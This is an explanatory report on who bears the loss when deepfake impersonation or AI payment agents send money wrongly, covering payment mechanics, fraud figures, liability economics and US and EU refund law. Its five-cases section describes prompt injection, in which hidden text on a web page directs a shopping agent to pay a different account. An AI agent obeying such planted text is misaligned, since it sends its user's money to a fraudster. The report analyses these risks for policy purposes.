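# Who bears the loss when AI impersonation or AI agents send money wrongly

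## How AI leads to wrong payments and who can be left with the loss

A payment goes wrong when money leaves an account for a person or purpose the account holder did not want. AI contributes to this in two ways. First, criminals use it to make deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, video or images that copy a real person. A deepfake can pass for a customer when a bank checks identity, or for a daughter, a bank official or a finance director when somebody is deciding whether to pay. Second, users have begun to let AI agents, software built on an AI model that takes actions on their behalf, make payments for them. An agent can misread its instructions or follow instructions that a stranger has planted.

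The account holder bears the loss at first, because the money leaves their account. The thief who should repay it has usually disappeared, and there is no thief when an AI agent made the mistake on its own. Refund laws, contracts, card network rules and lawsuits then determine whether the loss moves to someone else. Who that could be depends on how the payment was sent.

### From instruction to settlement

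Suppose a woman in Leeds gets a call, carried by her telecom company, from a man who sounds like her bank's fraud team and tells her to move £4,000 to a "safe" account. In her banking app, she enters a name, an account number and the amount, then confirms. Her bank, the sending bank, has a few seconds to check her login, compare the name she entered with the name on the receiving account, and score the payment against her usual habits. It can warn her, hold the payment or refuse it. If the payment goes ahead, the bank debits her account and sends a message through a payment system, typically Faster Payments in Britain, and the receiving bank credits its customer almost at once. The two banks settle later through accounts at the central bank, but this does not help her. The receiving account often belongs to a money mule, someone who lets criminals use an account, and the £4,000 may be in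 a third account or in cryptocurrency before she hangs up.

After that she depends on a recall, in which the sending bank asks the receiving bank to freeze and return whatever is left. The receiving bank may ask for an indemnity first, in case its own customer has a right to the money. The outcome depends mostly on speed. British payment providers share a platform for warning the receiving firm in real time, which greatly improves the chance of a freeze, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body.

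The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a success rate for American recalls. A team at IC3, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, contacts banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2025 it acted in 3,900 incidents, in which criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. In one incident, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 after an email that imitated their attorneys. The real attorneys tried the receiving bank without success, but the FBI team reached it and found the whole sum still in the account. The 58 per cent rate overstates the success of recalls in general, because people reported losses of $20.9 billion to the centre that year and the team froze only about 3 per cent of that amount. More than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, where there is often no receiving bank to contact. The FBI has also seen criminals who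 take over an account send 50 or more transfers at the same time to different accounts at several banks.

A card payment has more stages than that and leaves more time to stop or reverse it. The cardholder, or an agent holding the card details, gives them to a merchant. The merchant's payment provider sends a request through the card network (Visa or Mastercard, for example) to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within a second or two. An approval only reserves the money, and the merchant can still cancel until it submits the transaction. Over the next day or several days after submission, the issuing bank pays the merchant's provider, which pays the merchant. For some months afterwards, the cardholder can dispute the charge, and the issuing bank can reverse the payment along the same route under the network's dispute rules. This reversal is called a chargeback.

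A chargeback works because the payment usually went to a real shop, with an account that its payment provider can debit. After a fraudulent transfer, the recipient's account is empty. This difference probably helps explain a pattern in 2025 figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Credit cards came up most often in fraud reports, but consumers lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

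Other companies are involved in the payment but never hold the money. A telecom company carries the call, and an online platform may show the advertisement or host the false profile. An AI developer builds the model or the cloning tool. If an agent makes the purchase, a deployer (the company that offers or runs the agent, sometimes the developer itself) stands between the user and the merchant. None of these companies can reverse a transfer, so they bear a loss only if a statute, a court or a contract assigns it to them. But they can act before the victim opens the banking app. Mobile networks already send British banks live signals about possible scams in progress, and when UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform, the platform's detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30 per cent.

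UK Finance traced 66 per cent of British authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases, in which the victim is deceived into sending the transfer themselves, to online sources in 2025 and 17 per cent to telecoms. The telecom cases were larger on average, accounting for 28 per cent of losses against 32 per cent for online cases. In the first half of 2026 each accounted for 33 per cent of losses, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance represents banks and wants technology and telecom companies to share the cost, so it has an interest in how much fraud is traced to them. Its figures rely on where victims believe the contact began, which they do not always know, and it does not present them as definitive.

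### Five cases

The same five cases serve to test every rule in the sections that follow.

1. A cloned voice or face gets past a bank's identity check. A criminal rings the bank with a copy of the customer's voice, or feeds a synthetic face to the app's camera, and sends the customer's money away. The customer may be asleep at the time.
2. A consumer is deceived into sending money. A father hears what seems to be his daughter, crying after a car accident, and transfers the bail money she asks for.
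3. A company employee is deceived into sending money. A finance clerk joins a video call with what look like senior colleagues and makes the transfers they request, as happened at the engineering firm Arup in 2024.
4. An agent makes a mistake of its own. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines one that has $5,000 to spend on a family holiday and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend.
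5. A third party manipulates an agent. A web page contains a line of text, invisible to a human shopper, that directs any agent reading it to pay a different account. The technique goes by the name of prompt injection.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Under most existing law, the first question is whether the account holder authorised the payment. UK Finance defines unauthorised fraud as a transaction that a third party carries out without the account holder's authorisation, and authorised fraud as one in which the account holder is tricked into sending the money. The distinction depends mostly on who gave the instruction, not on whether that person understood what was going on. The reasoning long predates AI. A bank does its job when it follows its customer's instruction, even an unwise or unfortunate one, but it has no permission to pay out the customer's money on a stranger's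 instruction.

(The card industry muddies this by using "authorisation" for the issuing bank's approval of a transaction. A thief's purchase with stolen card details can be authorised in that sense and unauthorised in the legal one. Here the word always refers to the account holder's consent.)

British banks refund almost all cases of card fraud, which make up most unauthorised fraud, but victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud recover less. In 2025 they got back £354 million of the £576 million they lost, or 61 per cent, even though Britain had by then made reimbursement compulsory for many of them. Holders of business and other non-personal accounts recovered only 46 per cent of their losses.

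When the cloned voice fools the bank, the payment is unauthorised. The customer did nothing, but the bank's records show a successful identity check, so the dispute will be over what those records prove. The payments by the deceived father and the deceived clerk are both authorised, because each chose to send the money. The clerk's employer is in a worse position than the father, because many of the rules that help consumers in this situation exclude companies, or at least the larger ones.

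A deepfake can lead to either an authorised or an unauthorised payment, depending on who carries out the transaction. If the caller asks the woman in Leeds to read out the one-time passcode on her phone, then uses it to send the £4,000 himself, the payment is unauthorised because a third party made it. The voice, the lie and the loss are the same as when she makes the transfer herself. UK Finance describes coaxing passcodes out of customers as a prevalent way of compromising cards.

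Payments made by AI agents fit the existing categories even less well. When Wagman's imaginary agent books the wrong weekend, the payment looks authorised because the user gave the agent permission to spend. But nobody was tricked, and the airline delivered exactly what the agent ordered. In the prompt injection case there is a fraudster, but the user's own agent sent the money, using access the user had given it. The British definition of APP fraud covers a person who is tricked into authorising a payment. The agent is not a person, and the user may have known nothing about the payment. It is an open question whether the planted text makes the payment unauthorised.

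### The amounts, and how much of them is AI

British payment fraud losses came to £1.28 billion in 2025, of which £703 million was unauthorised and £576 million was authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Scammers posing as the police or a bank took £55.5 million, other impersonators took £36.9 million, and "CEO fraud", in which the scammer poses as a company's boss, took £5.6 million, together about 17 per cent of APP losses. All three had fallen to their lowest for at least four years, even as voice cloning became cheap. For the first half of 2026, Business Quarter reports APP losses of £316 million, up 22 per cent on a year earlier, and unauthorised losses of £343.5 million, down 2 per cent.

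In the United States, by contrast, losses to imposter scams rose by nearly 20 per cent in 2025 to $3.5 billion, and the FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of them. FTC data show that close to $1 billion of that went to people impersonating businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million to people impersonating government. The FBI's separate count overlaps with the FTC's, so the two cannot be added together.

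Only the FBI puts a number on AI. It did so for the first time in the 2025 edition, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted: 22,364 complaints and $893 million. Set against all losses in the same categories, the AI part looks like this (the percentages follow from the FBI's totals):

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI share |
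|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All crime types | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, the company fraud of the third case, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier, by email or increasingly by voice, and redirects a payment. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, like the one to the father, account for a little over $5 million. Taken at face value, these figures show that AI impersonation of bosses and relatives is a small part of American fraud, and that most AI-related losses come from investment schemes, where the AI may be a fake video of a celebrity or a chatbot holding thousands of conversations at once.

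The table is an uncertain measure of the losses AI causes. A complaint counts as AI-related when the person complaining mentions AI, but victims do not suspect a good clone. The FBI reads the gap between $632 million and total investment fraud losses as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. The sending bank does not know either, since it sees the payment and not the phone call. The figures may also include losses that did not involve AI. A victim may mistake a good human mimic for a clone, and "AI-related" might cover a bogus trading scheme that merely advertised itself as powered by AI. Even if every use of AI were correctly identified, the figures would not show how much loss AI caused, because some of these victims would have paid a human caller anyway.

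UK Finance sorts APP fraud by the story the victim was told, which also hides the use of AI. If a deepfaked celebrity recommends a fake fund, UK Finance counts the loss under investment scams rather than impersonation. Investment scam losses reached a record £221.5 million in 2025. The fall in impersonation losses is therefore weaker evidence against a rise in deepfake fraud than it first appears.

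The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, in figures reposted as beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this estimate and the group's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's figures. The group seems to have applied the same multiplier for unreported crime to every category, in which case its estimate adds no further information about AI. Fraud is certainly underreported, and the FTC thinks its full cost to American consumers in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

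The indirect evidence on whether cloned voices are fooling banks' own checks is mixed. One would expect to see this fraud in British telephone banking, but losses there fell by 53 per cent in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to software that recognises customers' voices and partly to fewer people banking by phone. However, the fraud prevention body Cifas logged more than 220,000 British fraud cases of all kinds in the first half of 2026, a record for the period. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reported that account takeover and identity fraud were driving the rise. Criminals can get into accounts with stolen passwords as well as synthetic faces, so the record cannot be attributed to deepfakes.

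Neither the FBI's list of crime types nor UK Finance's eight kinds of APP scam has a separate category for losses caused by agents. These losses may still be small. At the end of 2026, agents can pay merchants, but ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November, still asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that users will come to approve the original instruction instead of each purchase. From then on, a payment caused by an agent's mistake or by text a stranger had planted would go out without a human check.

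## The economics of placing a fraud loss

When a customer loses £5,000 to a scammer nobody can find, a refund shifts the loss to the bank. For this reason, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator did not focus on the refunds themselves when it weighed the costs and benefits of compulsory reimbursement in *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), calling them "in a sense, a transfer". A liability rule can still change how many people lose money to scams, how badly each loss hurts, and how much everyone spends on disputes.

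Those effects match the costs that Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of accident law, wanted the law to keep down. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, list them as the costs of injuries and of avoiding them, of spreading risk, and of administration. Calabresi proposed putting liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. In the conventional analysis that grew out of this work, the first goal is to get people to take the precautions that are worth their cost, and the second is to spread the remaining risk, according to Geistfeld (2014) in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*. Calabresi also held that a rule could be rejected as unjust even if it had the lowest cost.

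The theory's standard examples are drivers and bicyclists. Fraud is not quite the same, because the thief does the harm and a bank that carried out a customer's instruction could at most have stopped it. The economics still applies, because the thief will not pay and the question is which of the other parties would do most to prevent the next loss.

### The formula

The aim is to minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected loss, p × D, where p is the chance of a loss given those precautions and D is its size. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates this with an accident that costs 100. With no care, it happens 15 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10 per cent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 per cent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care prevents more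 accidents. Similarly, some fraud is cheaper to tolerate than to stop, especially once the cost of a precaution includes delays to genuine payments, such as a house purchase held up for two days by a scam check.

Under strict liability, a party must pay for every loss, so it will choose the best level of care out of self-interest. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks proper. Shavell shows that this leads to the same level of care if the court sets the standard correctly.

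To set a standard of care, a court has to know what each precaution costs and how well it works. Under strict liability, it needs to know only the size of the loss. Strict liability also encourages kinds of care that a court can't easily inspect. A court can readily check whether a bank compared the payee's name with the name on the account, but would struggle to tell whether the bank tuned its fraud-scoring model well. A bank that only has to meet a standard of care has no reason to ask whether a first payment to a stranger should be instant at all, but a bank that pays for all the fraud on instant transfers does have one.

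### An invented example: 200 deepfake scams

Suppose customers of one bank make a million transfers in a year, and in 200 of them a deepfake deceives the customer, who loses £5,000. The probability of a loss, p, is then 1 in 5,000, and the size of each loss, D, is £5,000. The expected loss is £1 per transfer, or £1 million in all.

The bank can spend £300,000 on a control that prevents half the scams. Customers can ring back whoever asked for the money, using a number they already had. This takes £200,000 worth of their time (20p per transfer, or a minute at £12 an hour) and prevents 10 per cent of the scams. The voice-cloning company can spend £50,000 checking that the owner of each voice has consented, which prevents 20 per cent. Suppose each percentage applies to the scams that the other precautions let through.

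| Precautions bought | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Call-backs | £200,000 | £900,000 | £1,100,000 |
| Consent check | £50,000 | £800,000 | £850,000 |
| Bank control | £300,000 | £500,000 | £800,000 |
| Bank control and consent check | £350,000 | £400,000 | £750,000 |
| All three | £550,000 | £360,000 | £910,000 |

The bank control and the consent check are worth buying, but the call-backs are not, because they cost £2 in time for every £1 they save. Who would buy any of these measures depends on who bears the loss.

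**If victims bear the loss**, the bank won't buy its control and the cloning company won't buy the consent check, because neither would save anything by doing so. Customers have a reason to take care, but the only precaution open to them costs more than it is worth. No one takes a precaution, so the total stays at £1 million.

In principle, customers could fix this by paying the bank for protection. The control costs 30p per transfer and saves 50p, so a bank that offered protected transfers for a small fee ought to win business. Shavell makes this argument about product warranties, but explains that it can fail because customers won't pay for cover against a risk they think does not exist. If buyers don't know that an electric pencil sharpener can throw off splinters, for example, no maker gains by covering the injuries. Similarly, few people choosing a current account think about the risk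 of a fraudster cloning a relative's voice, so a bank may gain little by offering protection against it.

**The sending bank bears all of it.** The bank now buys the control, because spending £300,000 saves it £500,000. The total falls to £800,000. The consent check would save a further £100,000 for £50,000, but the cloning company has no reason to buy it. The bank could offer to pay for the check, which is plausible with one bank and one cloning company. It is much less plausible with dozens of each, because the bank does not know which tool made the voice and would share the benefit with its competitors. The law can instead give the bank recourse, a right to recover from the cloning company some of the money it has refunded.

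**The bank bears half.** The control would save the bank £250,000 but cost £300,000, so the bank does not buy it. Customers, who bear the other half, have even less reason to ring back than before. The total is again £1 million. Splitting the loss equally here moves £500,000 from victims to the bank but prevents no fraud. The bank recovers the cost of the control only if it bears at least 60 per cent of the loss.

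The result is this stark because the bank must buy the whole control or none of it. If a weaker version were available, a bank bearing half the loss might buy that. A control may also save staff time and leave fewer customers angry, which would lower the 60 per cent figure. But a party that bears less of the loss generally has less reason to prevent it. In an example from Shavell, an accident's expected cost is 18, but a cap on damages leaves the liable party facing only 10, so it rejects any precaution that costs between 10 and 18.

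British regulators applied similar reasoning when they considered cutting the maximum refund from £415,000 to £85,000. PYMNTS's *Liability Remains Murky Despite Reduction in UK Push Payments Fraud Fine* reported that they predicted a "small decrease" in payment providers' incentives to prevent fraud. One would expect a small effect, since the lower cap would affect few claims. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) estimated that refunds would still cover about 90 per cent of consumers' losses by value.

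### When more than one party can take care

Placing the loss on the least-cost avoider works best when one party's precaution would remove the whole risk. If the injurer can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the victim can prevent it by spending 20, the injurer should spend the 10 and the victim should do nothing. Shavell warns that this approach misleads in the ordinary case, where both parties should take precautions.

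In the invented example, the cloning company's consent check costs 25p per pound of loss prevented, the bank's control 60p and call-backs £2, so the company looks like the least-cost avoider. But if it bears the whole loss, it buys its check, the bank buys no control, and the total cost is £850,000. Although the bank's control costs more, it prevents far more loss, so the total would be lower if the bank bore the loss.

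With these figures, no split of the loss between the bank and the cloning company would lead both to buy their precautions. If the consent check is already in place, the bank's £300,000 control prevents a further £400,000 of losses, so the bank will buy it only if it bears at least three quarters of the loss. If the control is already in place, the cloning company's £50,000 consent check prevents a further £100,000, so the company will buy it only if it bears at least half. Those shares add up to more than the whole loss. If the two precautions stopped different scams, shares of 60 and 25 per cent would be enough, and a 70:30 split would work. The right split therefore depends on how far the precautions overlap, which legislators are unlikely to know.

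A standard of care avoids the arithmetic problem. Suppose the cloning company pays for the whole loss if it skipped the consent check, and the bank pays for it otherwise. The company would then pay for the check to avoid a bill of several hundred thousand pounds, and the bank would pay for the control because it bears the whole remaining loss. Shavell analyses a rule with the same structure for injurers and victims, strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence. Under that rule, one party takes care to avoid bearing the loss, and the other takes care because it is left with the loss. The drawback is that somebody must decide what proper care was, which requires knowing what the other side could have done. Here somebody must also prove which company's tool made the voice.

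Shavell shows that when the standard is uncertain, parties who fear being wrongly found negligent tend to take more care than is worthwhile. A doctor, for example, may order a redundant test because it will look good in the records. The equivalent for a bank would be blocking many genuine payments.

### A party too poor to pay

All of this assumes that the liable party can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because nobody can collect more from them. They will therefore take too little care, and someone with few enough assets will take none. They also have less reason to insure, since 70% of the premium would cover $70,000 they would never have to pay.

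If the cloning company in the example has assets of £40,000 and is liable for every scam, it will not spend £50,000 on the consent check, because it can lose no more than £40,000 by going bust. Large companies can also have too little incentive to prevent harm when one flaw hurts so many people at once that the losses exceed the company's assets. No one can hold an anonymous developer liable for a free cloning tool posted online.

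One remedy is to hold a richer party responsible for a poorer one it partly controls, as the law does with employers and employees. This is a good argument for making the receiving bank bear part of a fraud loss. The money mule probably has nothing, but the bank chose to open the mule's account and can monitor the payments through it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring a minimum of assets or insurance before a party may carry on a risky activity. Such a requirement could shut out small firms that would have done little harm. Compulsory insurance makes parties more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, and less careful if it cannot. An insurer could probably verify that a consent check exists, but it would be harder to verify that the check works. If insurance also fails, the state can require the precaution directly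 or make omitting it a crime.

### Moral hazard

The usual objection to refunding victims is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In theory the objection is sound. Shavell gives a case where care by the injurer costs 3, care by the victim costs 2, and the total cost is 15 if neither takes care, 13 if only the injurer does and 11 if both do. With full compensation, only the injurer takes care, so the total is 13. Victims could reduce losses by 4 by spending 2, but they have no incentive to do so because the injurer bears those losses. Excluding careless customers from refunds is meant to restore that incentive.

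Making people bear a loss gives them a reason to be careful, but only about risks they notice. A father who thinks he is hearing his daughter doesn't weigh £5,000 against the trouble of a phone call, because he sees no risk. Axiom Economics' *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, prepared for the British regulator, looks to behavioural economics to explain why consumers are vulnerable, whereas deterrence theory assumes rational, forward-looking people. Even people who bear a loss often fail to guard against it. Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* retells a believable anecdote from a comment on a security blog. A man going through his dead mother's bank records found that a pornography site had taken $75 a month for five years without either parent noticing.

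People who are promised a refund still have reasons to be careful. Ronald Mann, a law professor whose 2005 article Facciolo quotes, lists the hassle of reversing a charge, doubt that the bank will pay, and ignorance of one's rights.

The reply is weaker when the customer has been warned. If the banking app tells the father that this looks like a scam, the prospect of a refund might make him more likely to tap "continue". It might also discourage people from taking precautions in advance, such as agreeing on a family password. Britain's compulsory reimbursement of deceived customers is the closest thing to a test of how large these effects are.

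Moral hazard applies to companies as well as customers, although people usually raise it against customers. In the invented example, when victims bear the loss, the bank and the cloning company both neglect precautions because someone else pays, which wastes £250,000 a year. When the bank refunds everyone, customers stop ringing back, but this wastes nothing because the call-backs were never worth their cost. If call-backs were cheaper or more effective, stopping them could be wasteful.

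### Spreading the loss and settling it cheaply

Some scams will succeed whatever anyone does. Losing £5,000 can cause one household to miss rent, but spread over a million transfers, the loss is half a penny each. In the example, 80p per transfer would pay for the bank's control and refund every remaining victim. As with insurance, roughly, all customers then share the cost of fraud, careful or not, through fees or worse interest rates.

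Spreading losses has limits, however. *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi* lists high transaction costs and correlated risks among the reasons liability is a poor form of insurance. Deepfakes could well produce correlated losses, since a cloning method that beats one bank's defences may beat every bank's in the same week. A large bank could absorb that, but the British regulator said it was unsure how the original £415,000 limit would affect the solvency of smaller payment firms.

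Deciding who pays also costs money. If investigators and lawyers spent £500 on each of the 200 scams to find out whether the customer had been careless, the bill would be £100,000, as much as the losses call-backs could have prevented. Making the customer prove that the bank was careless is no better. Facciolo observes that this is "very difficult (if not impossible)" under the American law of cheques, because the law measures a bank's ordinary care by what other banks in the area do.

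Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin brought these considerations together for payments in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987). As Facciolo summarises it, they judge a rule by how well it spreads losses, how well it reduces them, and what it costs to impose them. If only the financial institution can reduce the loss, it should pay. If the consumer can help too, they should share the loss, with a low limit on the consumer's share. Neither case should involve an inquiry into fault.

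The low limit distinguishes this rule from the failed half-and-half split. Suppose each victim in the example bears a fixed £100 and the bank bears the other £4,900. The control now saves the bank £490,000, so the bank still buys it. Customers have something to lose, and nobody needs a hearing to decide whether the father should have recognised his daughter's voice. Cooter and Rubin were writing about payments the customer had not authorised, and their scheme places the loss on a consumer, a bank or both, but never on the cloning company.

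When a cloned voice gets past a bank's identity check while the customer is asleep, the bank is clearly the party that can reduce the loss, and on this theory it should pay. The deceived father could have done a little to prevent his loss, which suggests he should bear a small fixed share. A deceived company is different because its payments are larger, yet calling back takes the same minute whether the transfer is £500 or £500,000. With the other numbers unchanged, call-backs become worthwhile as the only precaution once the average loss passes £10,000, and as an addition to the other two precautions once it passes £25,000. A finance department that moves such sums every day can also make call-backs a fixed rule rather than relying on a clerk to become suspicious.

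## Payments the customer did not authorise

American and European law broadly follow the economic theory when a thief takes money and the customer had no part in it. The bank refunds the customer and is left to pursue the thief. In the United States, customers can lose that refund mainly by reporting the theft late, while in Europe they can lose it mainly by having been very careless beforehand.

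### The American rule

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, cover electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

The process begins with notice to the bank. Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that a customer can give notice by phone, in writing or in person. The notice counts once the customer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives the message. The bank also counts as notified if it has reason to believe a theft has happened, even before the customer contacts it.

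The bank then has ten business days to investigate. It can usually take up to 45 days, but only if it provisionally credits the account, though it may hold back up to $50. If the dispute goes to court, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

How much the customer can lose depends on timing. These are the limits when the thief used a lost or stolen "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account:

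| When the customer reports | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | The amount above, plus everything taken between the 60th day and the report |

For the higher amounts, the bank must also show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. Benton gives two examples that differ only in the order of the transfers. In both, a thief steals a debit card on Monday, and the owner finds out that day but waits until Friday to report it. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the owner can lose $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the owner can lose only $150. A report by Wednesday would have stopped Thursday's transfer but not Tuesday's,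 so the owner bears only $50 of Tuesday's transfer.

If the thief did not use an access device, the first two limits do not apply. A customer who reports the theft within 60 days of the statement loses nothing, and one who reports later bears only what the thief takes from the 61st day on.

Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise a customer's liability limits, and the bank can't raise them by contract. This is close to the rule Cooter and Rubin recommended, in which the customer bears a low fixed share of the loss regardless of fault. Liability for larger amounts depends mostly on what customers do after they know about a theft, when the prospect of losing money can change their behaviour. The 60-day limit is harsher because it also applies to people who never read their statements. The couple in Facciolo's anecdote, who missed a $75 monthly charge for five years,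 would probably recover only the first few payments.

### The European rule and the *Tukowiecka* ruling

The EU's current law is the second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, and British law still follows much the same model. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can make the customer bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or credential, unless the customer could not have detected the loss, theft or misappropriation before the payment.

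Customers who break their security obligations through gross negligence bear the whole loss. Gross negligence means carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake. The directive's example is keeping a credential next to the card where others can easily see it. An American who did the same with a PIN would lose at most $50 if they reported promptly.

A European customer can also lose the refund by reporting late. The customer must report without undue delay and within 13 months. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025) concerned a man who disputed a series of daily withdrawals from his gold deposit account. The Court held that a customer who knows of an unauthorised payment and delays reporting it, deliberately or through gross negligence, loses the refund even if they report it within the 13 months.

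Until October 2026, it was unclear whether a bank could withhold a refund while it argued that the customer had been grossly negligent. The case that settled this, known by the fictitious name *Tukowiecka*, began with a woman in Poland who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link that appeared to come from the sales platform but led to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief used them to transfer about €700 out of her account. She told her bank the next day, but it refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent with her login details.

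The Polish court hearing her claim against the bank, PKO BP, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a customer's gross negligence entitles the bank to refuse an immediate refund (EUR-Lex, 2025). The Court ruled on 15 October 2026 that it does not. Under the Court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026), the bank must refund first and can then seek the money back from the customer if it proves that she caused the loss deliberately or through gross negligence. The bank can refuse the immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court, had proposed the same answer in the Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-70/25* (2026).

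The ruling does not change who must legally bear the loss in the end, because a grossly negligent customer still owes the money. But it probably changes the result of many small cases. Few people would hire a lawyer over €700, so whoever holds the money during the dispute will often keep it, and that is now the customer instead of the bank. As a related reason for the ruling, the Court said that if banks could refuse a refund at the outset, customers would have to start proceedings themselves, at their own cost and inconvenience.

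Banks will presumably still pursue large sums. They also have to change how they handle claims, as Chambers' *Refund First, Argue Later* warned before the judgment. A bank can keep investigating whether the customer was negligent, but it can't delay the refund until it finishes.

### What the coming EU regulation changes

This protection may not last long, because the EU is about to replace the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators had settled the text by April 2026, six months before the judgment. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

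The rules would then apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*, which is based on the April text, gives 21 months for most of the regulation and 27 months for some articles. On either timetable, banks will have to follow *Tukowiecka* until at least the middle of 2028.

Article 56 of the April text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the next-day refund as the normal rule. But it adds an exception where the bank has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect gross negligence and gives them to the customer in writing. The bank then has 15 business days, about three weeks, to investigate and either pay or explain its refusal and tell the customer where to complain. If it refused the Polish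 seller, it would still hold the €700, and any further step would be up to her.

The delay protects the bank, which may never recover a refund once the customer has spent it. The objection is that the bank judges whether its own suspicion is justified, and keeps the money for three weeks if it decides in its own favour. How often banks use the exception will depend on how strictly regulators and courts interpret "objectively justified".

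Other articles favour the customer. Under Article 49, a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or changed it without the customer's consent, including with credentials obtained by fraud. Article 55 requires the bank to prove authorisation, and to produce supporting evidence if it alleges fraud or gross negligence. Before concluding against the customer, the bank must ask for their account of events, and it can't treat silence alone as proof. Article 60 keeps the €50 cap, which the bank or a dispute body can reduce, but grossly negligent customers still bear the whole loss.

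| | United States | EU today | EU under the new regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the bank has | 10 business days, or usually up to 45 days with a provisional credit | Until the end of the next business day | The same, or 15 business days if it has justified suspicion of gross negligence or customer fraud |
| Customer's share after a prompt report | $0 to $50 | €0 to €50 | €0 to €50 |
| Effect of gross negligence | None | Bank refunds first, then can recover the whole loss | Bank can refuse the refund after investigating |
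| Time limit for reporting | The customer's share can rise after 2 business days and again after 60 days | Without undue delay, 13 months at most | Without undue delay, 18 months at most |

### When a clone passes the bank's check

Suppose a criminal shows a synthetic face to a banking app's camera and sends $8,000 to a new payee while the customer is asleep. The customer reports the payment on waking, but the bank's log records a face match.

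A face check measures whether the face at the camera is close enough to the one on file, not whether the account holder agreed to the payment. A match is usually good evidence of consent, because the person at the camera is nearly always the customer. It is much weaker evidence once the customer disputes the payment, because the log shows a match whether the customer is lying or a cloned face passed the check.

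If 90 of 100 such complaints are true and 10 are false, the log still shows a successful check in all 100, so it can't help the bank identify the false ones. The bank needs evidence that would differ between true and false complaints, such as a login from an unfamiliar phone or earlier payments by the customer to the same payee. The bank holds most of this evidence, which is a good reason to give it the burden of proof.

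EU law treats login records the same way. Under Article 55, a record of successful authentication is "not necessarily" enough to prove authorisation or gross negligence, and the current directive has a similar rule. This applies even to strong customer authentication, the European requirement to confirm a payer's identity with at least two independent elements, such as a face and a registered phone.

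The customer in this example should therefore recover nearly everything. In the United States, the customer would lose at most $50 if they reported the payment promptly, and nothing if a copied face does not count as a stolen access device. In the EU, the customer should lose nothing, because they had no way to detect the copying. Gross negligence would also be hard to argue, because people can't keep their faces secret, and having your voice copied from a holiday video is hardly the same as failing to guard a password. These are inferences from general rules that lawmakers did not write with clones in mind.

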